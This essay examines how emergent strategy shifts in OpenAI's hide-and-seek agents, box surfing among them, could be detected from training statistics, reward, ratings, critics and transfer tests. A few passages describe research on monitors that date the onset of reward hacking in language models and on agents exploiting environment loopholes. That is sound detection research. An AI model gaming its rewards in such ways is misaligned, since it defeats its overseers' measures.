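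Other published dates show that the boundaries between phases are imprecise. In *AI bots learn to use tools while playing hide-and-seek*, an unsigned news summary, forts appear after 22 million games and ramp use about 70 million later, at 92 million. Baker and colleagues' figures are 25 million and 100 million. The two dates for ramp use are 8 million episodes apart, and the whole ramp-use phase lasted only about 10 million. The summary gives the same figure for surf defence as Quanta Magazine, 458 million, so both may have taken their numbers from the interactive chart in OpenAI's announcement.

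Measuring the curves directly wouldn't help much. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 500 million episodes, and the ramp-use phase takes up 2 percent of it, or 1.4 mm on a panel 7 cm wide. Each panel also has four main curves plus dotted lines for the separate runs. A reader can check that a curve rose in roughly the right place, but to tell whether it started to rise 3 million episodes before the boundary, she would have to measure less than half a millimetre.

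### What averaging three runs does to the order

The main curves are averages over three seeds, but the plot has only one set of phase boundaries. Unless all three runs changed strategy at the same time, the averaged counts can appear to change before a shift even if that didn't happen in any of the runs.

Suppose that hiders in each run suddenly go from locking two boxes to locking five, and that they do so after 340, 380 and 420 million episodes. (These numbers are invented.)

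| Episodes | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 350 million | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 400 million | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 450 million | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every run, the count and the strategy change at the same moment, but averaging the count across the three runs makes three sudden jumps look like a gradual change. If the researchers put the boundary at 380 million episodes, the middle of the three change points, the average starts to rise 40 million episodes earlier, so the count seems to change before the strategy. If they put it at 340 million, where the first run changes, the average doesn't reach its new level until 80 million episodes later, so the count seems to change after the strategy.

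The dotted lines for the separate runs partly solve this, since a reader can see whether they rise together. But to compare a run's counts with its strategy, she would also need to know when the strategy appeared in that run, and Baker and colleagues don't report this for each run. They also write that "as many as six" strategies emerge, which could mean that some runs produced fewer, though it may just be their phrasing.

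Three runs would be a small sample even if the dates were exact. If leads and lags were equally likely, a count would rise first in all three runs one time in eight by chance. It would have to rise first in five runs out of five for that probability to fall below one in twenty.

The order of the strategies seems more robust than their timing. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate network parameters, instead of one shared set, also went through all six stages but needed more experience. A timing such as 110 million episodes therefore describes one training setup, as would the number of episodes by which a count changed before a shift.

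### What it would take to settle the order

The team probably had what it needed to answer the question. Saved copies of the network from throughout a run are enough to replay any stage of training, and Baker and colleagues must have kept at least some, because in an appendix they sample policies from the different phases. A test could have gone like this:

1. Take a saved network from every million episodes around a transition, separately for each run.
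2. Play a few hundred games with each one.
3. Have somebody who hasn't seen the curves mark which games contain the new strategy.
4. Compare the point at which the share of marked games starts to climb with the point at which the count does.

The third step matters most because it dates the strategies independently of the counts. It is tedious but not difficult, and for ramp defence it would take about 20 saved networks per run to cover the 10 million episodes on either side of the shift.

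Outsiders are in a worse position because the documentation for OpenAI's release mentions no training logs or data behind the curves. The release contains the code that generates the environments and some example policies that a user can load and watch. A saved policy comes from one moment in training, so it can show what a strategy looks like but not whether a count rose before it. The remaining option is to repeat the training. In May 2024, a user asked on the repository's issues page whether anyone could reproduce it, and the request was still open when the page was archived.

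### The 270 million episodes before box surfing

The longest gap between shifts, from ramp defence to box surfing, is the best place to look for advance warning in the counts. It lasted almost three days at nearly 4 million episodes an hour.

The researchers write that they "originally believed" ramp defence would be the last stage and that two more strategies surprised them. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies had surprised the team, which suspected after ramp defence that the program had run its course. Baker told the magazine that "We were not expecting that to happen" when discussing surfing, and he described it to Benson as probably the team's biggest surprise. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that the team hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies.

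The researchers found out because they kept training the agents. Neither the paper nor the interviews explain whether they first noticed something in a video of a game or in a curve. A video seems more likely, because a seeker gliding across the arena on top of a box is easier to notice than a slight rise in average box movement, which could have many causes.

Baker and colleagues report no sign in any of the eight curves during those three days that another change was coming. This is some evidence that there was none, because they reported even the slight rise in box movement during surfing and would probably have mentioned a curve that moved before their biggest surprise. Their mistaken belief that training was finished is further evidence, since a curve that was clearly building towards a change would have given them reason to doubt it.

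Both arguments have a weakness. The researchers may have formed their belief while working on an earlier version of the environment, or before Kanitscheider had created the statistics, in which case they had no curves to be misled by. They may also not have looked for small changes afterwards. So although nobody has pointed to early movement in the counts in the published record, it would be too strong to conclude that there was none.

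It is also hard to say what an early sign of surfing would have looked like. The lock count for boxes might have risen as hiders built faster, or box movement in the main phase might have increased as seekers pulled at loose boxes, but neither would have suggested surfing to somebody who didn't know it was possible. Seekers climbing ramps that led nowhere or spending time on top of boxes would have been specific signs, but none of the eight statistics includes an agent's height.

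### Preconditions and warnings

The number of locked ramps must have risen about 270 million episodes before surfing began, but this was a precondition for surfing, not a warning of it. Seekers surfed from ramps that hiders had already locked at the edge of the play area. For a change to count as a warning, the event has to be more likely to happen soon after it than at other times, so the warning has to be absent for most of the time when the event isn't about to happen.

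Surfing doesn't strictly require locked ramps at the edge either. Physically, a seeker needs only a ramp it can climb, a loose box, and a simulator that lets it push itself along while standing on the box. Every episode started with all three, from the first day of training. But a seeker with a loose ramp had no reason to surf, since it could take the ramp straight to the fort. By locking the ramps far away, the hiders removed that easier route and made surfing worth learning.

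The count of locked ramps reflected a change in the incentives, but that change was in place for almost three days before seekers found a new strategy. An observer who checked the curves every 10 million episodes and took the locked ramps as a sign that seekers would find a new strategy before the next check would have been wrong 26 times in a row before being right. The number of unlocked boxes would have been an even worse predictor, because hiders had been leaving boxes unlocked since before the first forts.

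A more general rule works a little better. Each new strategy after fort building came from the team that had just lost its advantage, so an observer could use a jump in one team's counts to predict which team was likely to change next. The jump was of very little use for predicting when, since the longest wait was 27 times the shortest.

The same problem affects the end of the experiment, where the absence of a new strategy after surf defence is weak evidence that none was left to find. The run seems to have ended between 480 and 500 million episodes, at most about 42 million after surf defence appeared. This is less than a sixth of the time that the seekers needed to get past ramp defence. In *Ready or Not*, the education company DeepLearning.AI described surf defence as the "final, unbeatable strategy", and Baker and colleagues also doubt that there is a seventh strategy. They may well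 be right, since hiders who lock everything leave the seekers very little to use.

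## How early can an averaged count reveal a new strategy?

A new strategy moves an average only once enough episodes contain it. The number needed depends mostly on how much the strategy changes the statistic and on what else is changing at the same time in training.

### A rare strategy in a large average

Suppose that a statistic averages m0 in episodes without the new strategy and m1 in episodes with it. If a share p of all episodes contains the strategy, the overall average is

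(1 − p)·m0 + p·m1 = m0 + p(m1 − m0)

so the strategy moves the average by p(m1 − m0).

In an invented example of box surfing, the maximum box movement averages 6 m in episodes without surfing and 9 m in episodes with it. In both cases, it varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 3 m. If seekers surf in 1 percent of episodes, the overall average rises by 0.01 × (9 − 6) = 0.03 m. The average over n episodes also varies by chance, typically by 3/√n metres (the standard error).

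| Episodes averaged | Standard error | Rise if 1% of episodes contain surfing | Share of surfing needed for a rise of three standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.03 m | 1 standard error | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.003 m | 10 standard errors | 0.3% |
| 4 million (about an hour of training) | 0.0015 m | 20 standard errors | 0.15% |

Nobody could tell the rise from chance with 10,000 episodes, which is slightly less play than one of OpenAI's training buffers held. The rise would be unmistakable with a million episodes if nothing else were changing.

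The real gap between m1 and m0 was probably smaller than 3 m, since the maximum often comes from a box that nobody surfed. If surfing added only 0.5 m to the maximum, it would have to be six times as common to produce the same rise. If the "slight increase" reported for surfing was 0.1 m, surfing could have added 3 m in 3 percent of episodes or 0.5 m in 20 percent.

### Drift and differences between runs

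More episodes shrink the sampling noise but do nothing about two other sources of movement.

Between strategy shifts, the curves drift up or down as the agents get better at what they already do, and this drift can hide the start of a new strategy. Suppose hiders learn to fetch boxes from farther away, which raises the average by 0.003 m per million episodes. The average would rise 0.8 m over the 270 million episodes between ramp defence and surfing, and every 10 million episodes of drift would raise it as much as surfing in 1 percent of games. A program could subtract the drift if it were a straight line, but learning tends to be less regular than that, and a strategy that spreads slowly looks like drift at first.

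The other source of error is the difference between seeds. If the three runs settle at levels that differ by a standard deviation of 0.3 m, their average has a standard error of 0.3/√3 = 0.17 m, almost six times the effect of surfing in 1 percent of episodes. Even billions of episodes per run wouldn't reduce this error. Comparing each run with its own past removes the constant part of the difference, so a detector should work on one run at a time, though it still has to account for drift.

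### Change-point detection

An observer could simply raise an alarm when one reading is unusually high. But a small, lasting rise may never produce a single striking reading, and it is better to add up the evidence. The standard way to do this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) credits to the statistician E. S. Page. Let z_n be the n-th reading minus its expected value, in standard errors. Then

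W_0 = 0
W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + z_n − k)

and the alarm goes off when W_n reaches a threshold h. Readings more than k above the expected value push the sum up, and lower readings pull it down. Since the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of low readings doesn't delay the response to a later rise.

The general form of the method adds, at each step, the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is after the change than before it. For bell-shaped noise and a rise of δ standard errors, that logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). This is why *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives k = δ/2 as the best choice.

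Here is a short invented series. A program averages 10,000 episodes out of every million, so surfing in 1 percent of them raises each reading by one standard error. That makes k = 0.5, and the threshold is h = 4. In the middle columns, surfing starts at reading 7 and there is no drift. In the right-hand columns, there is no surfing, but the average drifts up by 0.003 m (a tenth of a standard error) per reading. The random noise is the same in both sets of columns.

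| Reading | z, surfing from reading 7 | W | z, drift only | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
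| 12 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | **4.1** |
| 13 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 2.0 | **4.6** | 2.4 | 5.9 |

Surfing sets off the alarm at reading 14, which covers the eighth million episodes after surfing began, or about two hours in. The ramp-use phase lasted only about 10 million episodes, so a similar delay would have taken up most of it. Drift alone sets off the alarm sooner, at reading 12.

Bigger samples make the detector faster but no better at distinguishing surfing from drift. If the program averages all million episodes for each reading, surfing raises a reading by ten standard errors, k becomes 5, and the alarm goes off at reading 7, as soon as surfing starts. But the drift becomes a full standard error per reading, and with the same noise values it also sets off the alarm at reading 7.

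The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for the general form of CUSUM: with a threshold of h, the delay is about h/D, where D measures how different the readings are before and after the change, and the average time to a false alarm grows like e^h. For a rise of one standard error, D is 1/2. A threshold of 6 then means a delay of about 12 readings and a false alarm every 400 or so, while a threshold of 22 means a delay of about 44 readings and a false alarm every few billion. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. But the proof assumes that the readings follow one fixed distribution until the change, and readings from agents that are still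 learning don't.

A recent experiment shows how much ordinary learning complicates change detection. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents on a task in which a "speaker" sees the colour of the goal and a "listener" has to move to it. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, they changed which landmark earned the reward. They monitored training with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of recent values with that of slightly older ones. They applied it to three versions of the agents' score per episode: the raw scores, the scores smoothed over eight episodes, and a measure of how abruptly the smoothed scores were changing. The delays and false alarms below are averages over three seeds.

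| Input to the test | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change | Episodes per false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 18,424 in one run; missed in two | 0 | – |
| Smoothed scores | 104 | 298 | about 67 |
| Abruptness of change | 251 | 11 | about 1,900 |

The delay of 104 episodes for smoothed scores is not evidence that the detector responded to the change. The last column shows that it raises a false alarm every 67 episodes, so it would soon go off after any event. The third version is slower but does seem to have responded to the change, since its delay is far shorter than its usual interval between false alarms. Its advantage probably comes from treating gradual movement as normal, which is the sort of correction that drifting curves in hide-and-seek would need. However, it would tend to miss a strategy that spread gradually. Its delay also varied a lot between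 seeds, averaging 251 episodes with a standard deviation of 196.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva introduced their change all at once, at a known time. In hide-and-seek, strategy shifts arise from the learning itself, so they are harder to separate from it.

### Statistics that respond sooner

Tracking only the extreme episodes improves detection less often than one might expect, even though the average responds slowly because most episodes dilute the effect. Suppose box movement follows a bell curve with the invented values above, and a program tracks its 99th percentile instead of its mean. When seekers surf in 1 percent of episodes, the 99th percentile rises by 0.09 m, three times as much as the mean. But its standard error over 10,000 episodes is 0.11 m, almost four times that of the mean, so it detects the change slightly less reliably.

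The upper tail can reveal a new strategy earlier than the mean when the strategy produces values that were rare before. If surfed boxes moved 15 m on average instead of 9 m, the mean would rise by three standard errors, while the share of episodes beyond the old 99th percentile would rise by more than seven standard errors. Surfing may have produced such values if the statistic measured path length, but almost certainly did not if it measured net displacement.

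It is often better to look at the episodes with unusually high rewards, because training favours strategies that score well. These episodes can be selected without knowing about surfing. Suppose that seekers do very well in 5 percent of episodes, including every episode with surfing. If they surf in 1 percent of all episodes, they surf in 20 percent of this group. With 10,000 episodes in total, the group has only 500, but its average box movement rises by 0.6 m, or 4.5 standard errors, compared with 1 standard error for the full sample.

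*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a count of this kind for language models. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a model on scores from a second model, the judge, and secretly gave bonus points for a particular quirk, such as praising its own answer. To date when the model began to exploit the bonus, they measured how common the quirk was among the highest-scoring answers and how far the bonus had pulled the score away from the judge's original one. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds to these measures. In some runs the dates were only 4 to 6 training steps apart, but in one they ranged from step 301 to step 443. Even when the exploit is known in advance, the date given for the start of a gradual change depends a good deal on how the start is defined.

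The most sensitive statistic is one designed for the specific strategy. For surfing, a program could use the simulator's data to count the episodes in which an agent spends at least ten timesteps on top of a moving box while grabbing it. If this happens by accident in one episode in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 episodes would contain 0.1 such episodes on average, and three or more would turn up by chance in only about one sample in 6,500. If seekers surfed in 0.03 percent of episodes, the expected count would be three. For average box movement to give a similarly clear signal, they would have to surf in a hundred times as many episodes, or 3 percent.

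The length of the warning depends on how fast the strategy spreads. If its share doubles every 2 million episodes, growing a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings, or about 13 million episodes. At the speed of OpenAI's training, this is about three and a half hours.

Somebody has to think of a measure before it can reveal a strategy, and the team did not expect surfing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment among other cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes, describes an earlier example. The first versions of the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to run away forever. The researchers then added walls and the penalty for leaving the play area. A measure of distance from the centre would have been easy to write, but it only seemed useful after the hiders had learned to run away.

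A partial solution is to log physical quantities that nobody has a particular reason to watch. Surfing would have changed each agent's height, whether it touched the floor, and how fast it moved while off the ground, and someone could have chosen to log these without thinking of surfing. The choice would still depend on what that person thought might matter.

### Detecting strategies nobody has named

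More general methods look for groups or outliers in records of whole episodes. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, tested one on hide-and-seek. Their method compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers for the whole group and another for each agent. It learns the compression by trying to reconstruct the agents' actions from these numbers, so games with similar behaviour should end up close together and form clusters. The researchers recorded 100 games with each of four networks that OpenAI had released, from phases ranging from running and chasing to ramp defence, then mixed the games together and removed the labels. The clusters matched OpenAI's phases well.

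This is encouraging, but early detection is harder. Each strategy made up a quarter of the games, and surfing wasn't among them. If surfing had been present in 1 percent of the 400 games, the method would have had four examples to find. The games also came from four separate points in training, without the gradual transitions between them. In a simpler two-agent game, Omidshafiei and colleagues followed behaviour throughout training. In one run, they found that the pair switched back and forth between two ways of cooperating because one agent kept changing its preference.

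Clustering during training can cause its own false alarms. *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regroups agents' trajectories at regular intervals into a preset number of classes, and notes that the labels can change each time. A plot of the size of "class 3" could therefore jump when the agents had done nothing new. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which studies language models, addresses a related problem by fixing its representation of outputs before training starts, so that later changes must come from the model's behaviour. It also lets the data determine the number of clusters, which matters here because a new strategy needs a new cluster.

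But a new cluster is not necessarily a new strategy. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped the trajectories of trained agents by similarity, without fixing the number of groups, and found that the number depended on how different two groups had to be to count as separate. A simulated walking robot's trajectories formed hundreds of groups even at the coarsest of three settings. A hide-and-seek monitor with hundreds of clusters might well put surfing in one of them, but it might also have many clusters for forts in different corners, and somebody would still have to look through them all.

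Language models can now help find new behaviour in records. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads records of AI agents at work and develops its own categories of behaviour, much as social scientists code interviews. Across six collections of records, it recovered 73 to 91 percent of the failure types that people had listed and found some they had missed. Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use training records to date the start of an exploit without knowing what the exploit was. Their best version found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 training steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each answer separately each missed three. The successful agent compared early answers with late ones, and many quirks are visible only in that comparison.

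Storage is a practical obstacle. In the hide-and-seek test by Omidshafiei and colleagues, each timestep's game state took 100 numbers per agent. At four bytes per number, one agent's view of a 240-step episode takes about 96 kilobytes, and 458 million episodes take 44 terabytes. The researchers suggest saving only the games that differ from the known clusters, though they didn't test this.

Such a filter could also serve as the alarm. Suppose it normally flags one episode in 10,000, or 100 per million. If seekers surf in 0.1 percent of episodes and the filter flags half of those, the number of flagged episodes rises from 100 to 600 per million, and five out of six of them show surfing. Someone who watched ten flagged games would almost certainly see it, compared with a 1 percent chance in ten random games. This assumes that the filter flags half of the surfing episodes, a figure nobody has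 measured for hide-and-seek. It could do so only if its input included something that surfing changes a lot, such as height.

Even a reliable early sighting would leave the time of the shift uncertain. *SimHack* (2026) studied when language models start to exploit flaws in their rewards, using 33 training set-ups and more than 19 million outputs. The exploit's initial frequency did not alone determine when it would take off, because training details and chance also mattered. A simulator that accounted for the training set-up predicted the onset with a median error of 11 percent. For surfing, which appeared after 380 million episodes, an error of that size would be about 43 million episodes.

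## Did reward or other measures track the shifts better?

Reward and other measures mostly didn't track the shifts better, although reward probably gave a clearer sign of box surfing than the movement statistics did. Reward and skill ratings can show that one team has become stronger, but they don't show what it is doing differently. Baker and colleagues hoped a set of tests would do better, but those tests were largely insensitive to the strategies.

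### Reward

Reward is the obvious alternative to the counts, since training only spreads strategies that score well. Nobody has to design it for a particular strategy, and it can change when agents surf, even if another box has moved farther than the surfed one.

If all the hiders are out of sight for a share h of the main phase, and nobody leaves the play area, each hider scores

144 × (2h − 1)

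and each seeker scores the same number with the opposite sign. A reward curve therefore shows only how h changes. Suppose h is 0.6, so that each hider scores 28.8. If the hiders learn to close their forts sooner while the seekers learn to fetch ramps sooner, h can stay at 0.6 although both teams have improved. It would also stay at 0.6 if neither team had learned anything. Baker and colleagues reject reward as a sufficient measure for this reason.

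Hider reward should rise when the hiders get ahead and fall when the seekers do, so it should rise with forts, fall with ramp use, rise with ramp defence, fall with surfing and rise with surf defence. But Baker and colleagues report in a footnote that it still decreased after the hiders discovered surf defence, which they think is because small teams ran out of time.

The defenders' score can fall even when their defence works. In an invented example, hiders stay hidden for 80 percent of the main phase in games without surfing and 40 percent in games with it.

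| | Games in which hiders lock every box | Games with surfing | Average share of time hidden | Hider reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before surf defence | 0% | 20% | 72% | 63 |
| After surf defence appears | 30% | 35% | 66% | 46 |

Surf defence works every time the hiders complete it. Their average score still falls, because they don't complete it in 70 percent of games, and the seekers now surf in half of those. The number of boxes locked during preparation rose with surf defence, so it tracked this shift better than the score did.

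For box surfing, reward probably tracked the shift better than box movement did. The footnote's wording ("still decreases") implies that hider reward was already falling as surfing spread, whereas box movement rose only slightly. But hider reward also falls when seekers get better at searching or chasing, so someone watching the reward curve might have realised that the seekers had gained an advantage without knowing that they were riding on boxes.

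In *AutoDIME*, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) tracked reward through the first four phases in a simpler version of the game, with one room, two boxes and one ramp. Hider reward fell, rose, fell and rose again, as one would expect. They nevertheless concluded that reward fluctuated too much to measure skill progression directly. They used the ramp's average displacement to detect ramp use, and its displacement during the preparation phase to detect ramp defence.

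Ramp movement seems a better measure of the shifts than reward. Hider reward falls, rises, falls and rises again, so a value of 20 could belong to almost any phase. The ramp's movement during preparation is much less ambiguous, since hiders have little reason to move it until seekers start to use it.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, made a similar choice. They reproduced the first four phases with the published settings and plotted reward across them. But when they doubled the size of the playground to compare how quickly agents learned ramp defence with different amounts of computing power, they plotted the number of ramps locked during preparation. Other researchers have simply shown examples of play. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) illustrates its four stages with traces of the agents' paths, and *AgentGarten*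 (2026) describes three behaviours, including a seeker that falls short on its first leap from a ramp, moves the ramp closer to the wall and tries again.

Reward is more useful when the opponents stay the same. Baker and colleagues used it to test how trained agents performed with more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. Hider reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders instead of one to three, or with three or four ramps instead of two. The agents weren't learning during this test, so the extra hiders and objects must have caused the decline. One could study training the same way, by having the current hiders play against seekers saved from earlier stages. If the hiders' score rose by more than chance would explain, the hiders must have changed.

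### Skill ratings

Rating systems extend this idea to many opponents. The best known is Elo, which chess organisations use to rank players. It gives each player a number r, and in the form set out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), the predicted probability that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player who is 1 point ahead wins 73 percent of games. (Chess uses larger numbers for the same differences.) Adding 100 to every rating wouldn't change these win rates, so the scale needs a reference point. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets perfect play to zero, which is possible on small boards because a program can play them perfectly. Hide-and-seek has no known perfect player, so an early network would have to serve as the reference.

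Hide-and-seek also has scores rather than winners. A researcher could count a game as a win for the hiders if they stay hidden for more than 72 of the 144 timesteps. She should also rate hiding and seeking separately, because the same network plays both roles and a single rating would mix the two skills. TrueSkill is better suited to teams than Elo. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe it in *TrueSkill(TM)* as a generalisation of Elo that infers individual skill from team results, tracks how uncertain each rating is and allows for draws.

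These ratings would remove the ambiguity about reward. If hiders and seekers improve together, each team beats older opponents more often, so both ratings rise while reward stays level. Baker and colleagues agree that ratings detect improvement more reliably than reward, but note that a higher rating doesn't show whether agents have found a new strategy or improved an old one.

The reason is that ratings use only the results of games. In this invented example, three versions of the hiders each play the same number of games against seekers that only chase and seekers that use ramps:

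| Hiders | Wins against chasers | Wins against ramp users | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build forts | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Build forts faster | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Build forts and lock ramps away | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Elo is fitted to each player's total number of wins, so it gives the same rating to the second version, which has improved an old strategy, and the third, which has learned a new one. The separate columns show the difference, because speed helps against both kinds of seeker while ramp defence helps only against ramp users.

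A rating depends heavily on the choice of opponents. Defending against ramps does not help hiders against seekers that have not yet learned to use ramps, and it takes time the hiders could have spent on the fort. A rating based only on those seekers could therefore fall just as the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

A single rating also assumes that skill is transitive, roughly that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) considers a case in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. Elo's formula would predict only 57 percent for the third result from the first two. A researcher who compared each saved network only with the one before it could therefore badly underestimate how much play had changed over a longer period.

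Progress can even go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) notes that in such games, a program that learns to beat its latest opponent may get no better against earlier ones. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) extends Elo by giving each player several extra numbers that describe these circular match-ups. The problem may be fairly mild in hide-and-seek, since the agents keep using their earlier skills. But this is a guess, because Baker and colleagues published no ratings or results between networks from different phases.

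### Food

In one variant of the game, hiders could also earn points by eating. Baker and colleagues placed five food pellets close together in the centre of the arena to see whether hiders would build their forts around something valuable. A pellet gave 1 point per timestep, shared by all the hiders, when a hider was close enough to eat it and the seekers could see none of the hiders. Hiders could earn these points only in the main phase.

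The agents went through the first four strategy phases, and the amount of food eaten changed direction at each shift. The middle column gives hider reward in Kanitscheider and Edwards's one-room game for comparison.

| Strategy phase | Hider reward, one-room game | Food eaten, food variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | Falls | Falls |
| Fort building | Rises | Rises |
| Ramp use | Falls | Levels off |
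| Ramp defence | Rises | Rises |

Food consumption follows this pattern because hiders need a secure shelter to eat for long, and the teams alternate in finding strategies that make shelters more or less secure. It should also be a more specific sign of forts than reward is. A hider that stays out of sight behind a distant wall earns the ordinary reward but can't eat, whereas one in a fort around the pellets can do both. Baker and colleagues found that food consumption was highly correlated with the hiders' ability to build stable forts.

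"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" doesn't explain why the hiders' food consumption levelled off instead of falling while the seekers were using ramps. One possibility is that the hiders were still getting better at enclosing the food, which made up for what they lost to ramps. Another is that a seeker needs time to fetch a ramp and climb in, and the hiders can eat until then.

The plateau is also the weak point of food as a measure. The same rise and levelling off would also appear if the hiders had just finished learning to build forts, so an observer with only this curve would probably miss ramp use altogether. Fort building and ramp defence both make the curve rise, so she would need to know the order of the strategies, or look at the ramps, to tell them apart. Baker and colleagues plotted about 400 million episodes of the variant and describe only four phases, so it provides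 no evidence about surfing.

Adding food also changed the game. Five pellets could give the hiders up to 5 points per timestep, compared with 1 for hiding, so they had a strong reason to build in the centre. A researcher could instead record how often hiders are hidden near the centre without rewarding them for it. But the hiders would then have no particular reason to build there, so the figure would depend mostly on where they happened to put their forts.

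### The critic's estimates

During training, a critic network also continually estimates how well each agent can expect to do. Kanitscheider and Edwards observed, anecdotally, that when a new skill emerged, these estimates changed rapidly in most situations, while the probabilities of different actions often changed much only at key moments, such as when an agent picked up a ramp. This makes sense because once seekers can climb into forts, a hider's prospects are worse everywhere inside one, even where its best action hasn't changed.

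They built on this by training two critics from different random starting points and measuring how much their estimates differed. The gap should be large where the outcome is still uncertain and shrink towards zero once there is nothing left to learn. A "teacher" program then earned rewards for placing the boxes and the ramp where the critics disagreed. With this teacher, 89 percent of runs reached ramp defence, compared with 25 percent when the objects started in random places. Each figure comes from a small number of runs (at least eight), but the difference is large.

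The result suggests that critics disagree more where agents can still learn something new. Their disagreement may therefore be a useful general signal of a strategy shift, because it can be measured without knowing in advance whether the new strategy involves ramps or boxes. However, Kanitscheider and Edwards used it to choose starting positions and didn't test whether it could date a shift. It also can't give much warning, because critics learn from completed games and can't predict a strategy that no agent has tried.

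A simpler signal is the critic's error, the difference between the score it predicts and the score the agent then gets. When a teacher selected tasks with large errors, every run reached ramp defence. But in a separate maze task, where a coin toss decided whether a game gave any reward, the same kind of teacher selected only easy mazes. The agent reached the goal quickly in these, so more of its score depended on the coin toss, and the error stayed large however much the agent learned. Luck could likewise trigger an alarm based on prediction error.

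### Transfer tests

Baker and colleagues instead proposed testing agents on tasks outside hide-and-seek. They designed five tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, then tried them on networks saved from each of the six phases. For four of the tasks, they reset the network's final layers and trained it further on the task (fine-tuning). For the fifth, Object Counting, they left the network unchanged and trained only a small classifier to predict the answer from the network's memory.

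| Task | What the agent has to do | Performance across the six phases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind a wall, then predict how many went each way | Best in phase 1, then declines |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then return to the starting point | Rises with every phase; phase 6 is 20% better than phase 1 |
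| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Improves overall |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Little relation to phase |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder from eight boxes | Little relation to phase |

Lock and Return comes closest to tracking the phases. But performance on it improves steadily, so it can't be used to locate any of the shifts. An improvement of 20 percent over five shifts is also only about 4 percent per shift, which would be hard to detect reliably with three seeds. Later phases also come after far more training, so the agents may have gradually become better at remembering places regardless of strategy.

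Testing networks from the 270 million episodes between ramp defence and surfing could separate the two explanations. If performance on Lock and Return also improved during that stretch, when no new strategy appeared, the task would be measuring experience more than strategy.

Object Counting changed more distinctively. The phase 1 network did extremely well, much better than all the others, and the ability disappeared in later phases. An observer would have known from the decline that something about the network had changed, but could not have linked it to a particular strategy, and Baker and colleagues give no reason for it. Counting doesn't seem to accompany skill at handling objects either. Among agents that they trained to explore, the ones with better object skills did worse at counting.

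The most surprising result is that a network from phase 1, before any tool use, did about as well at Shelter Construction as networks from later phases, even though agents in those phases built forts in game after game. In a separate comparison, a network trained on hide-and-seek reached the same final score as one trained from scratch but took slightly longer.

OpenAI writes that its team had seen the agents move objects precisely enough to build a shelter, but that the agents couldn't use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are entangled with the rest of what the network has learned. If so, a poor result on a transfer test doesn't mean the agents lack the skill. These tests would have missed fort building, the shift that shows up most clearly in the box statistics.

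They are also much slower to run than the counts, since four of the five involve a new round of training for every saved network.

### Movement without a strategy

Baker and colleagues' exploration experiments show that the counts also have a weakness. They trained agents without hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the count-based version, an agent that reached a situation for the N-th time earned a bonus of 0.1/√N, which is 0.1 for the first visit and 0.01 for the hundredth. The agents and objects all started in one quarter of the arena so that exploring would be rewarded.

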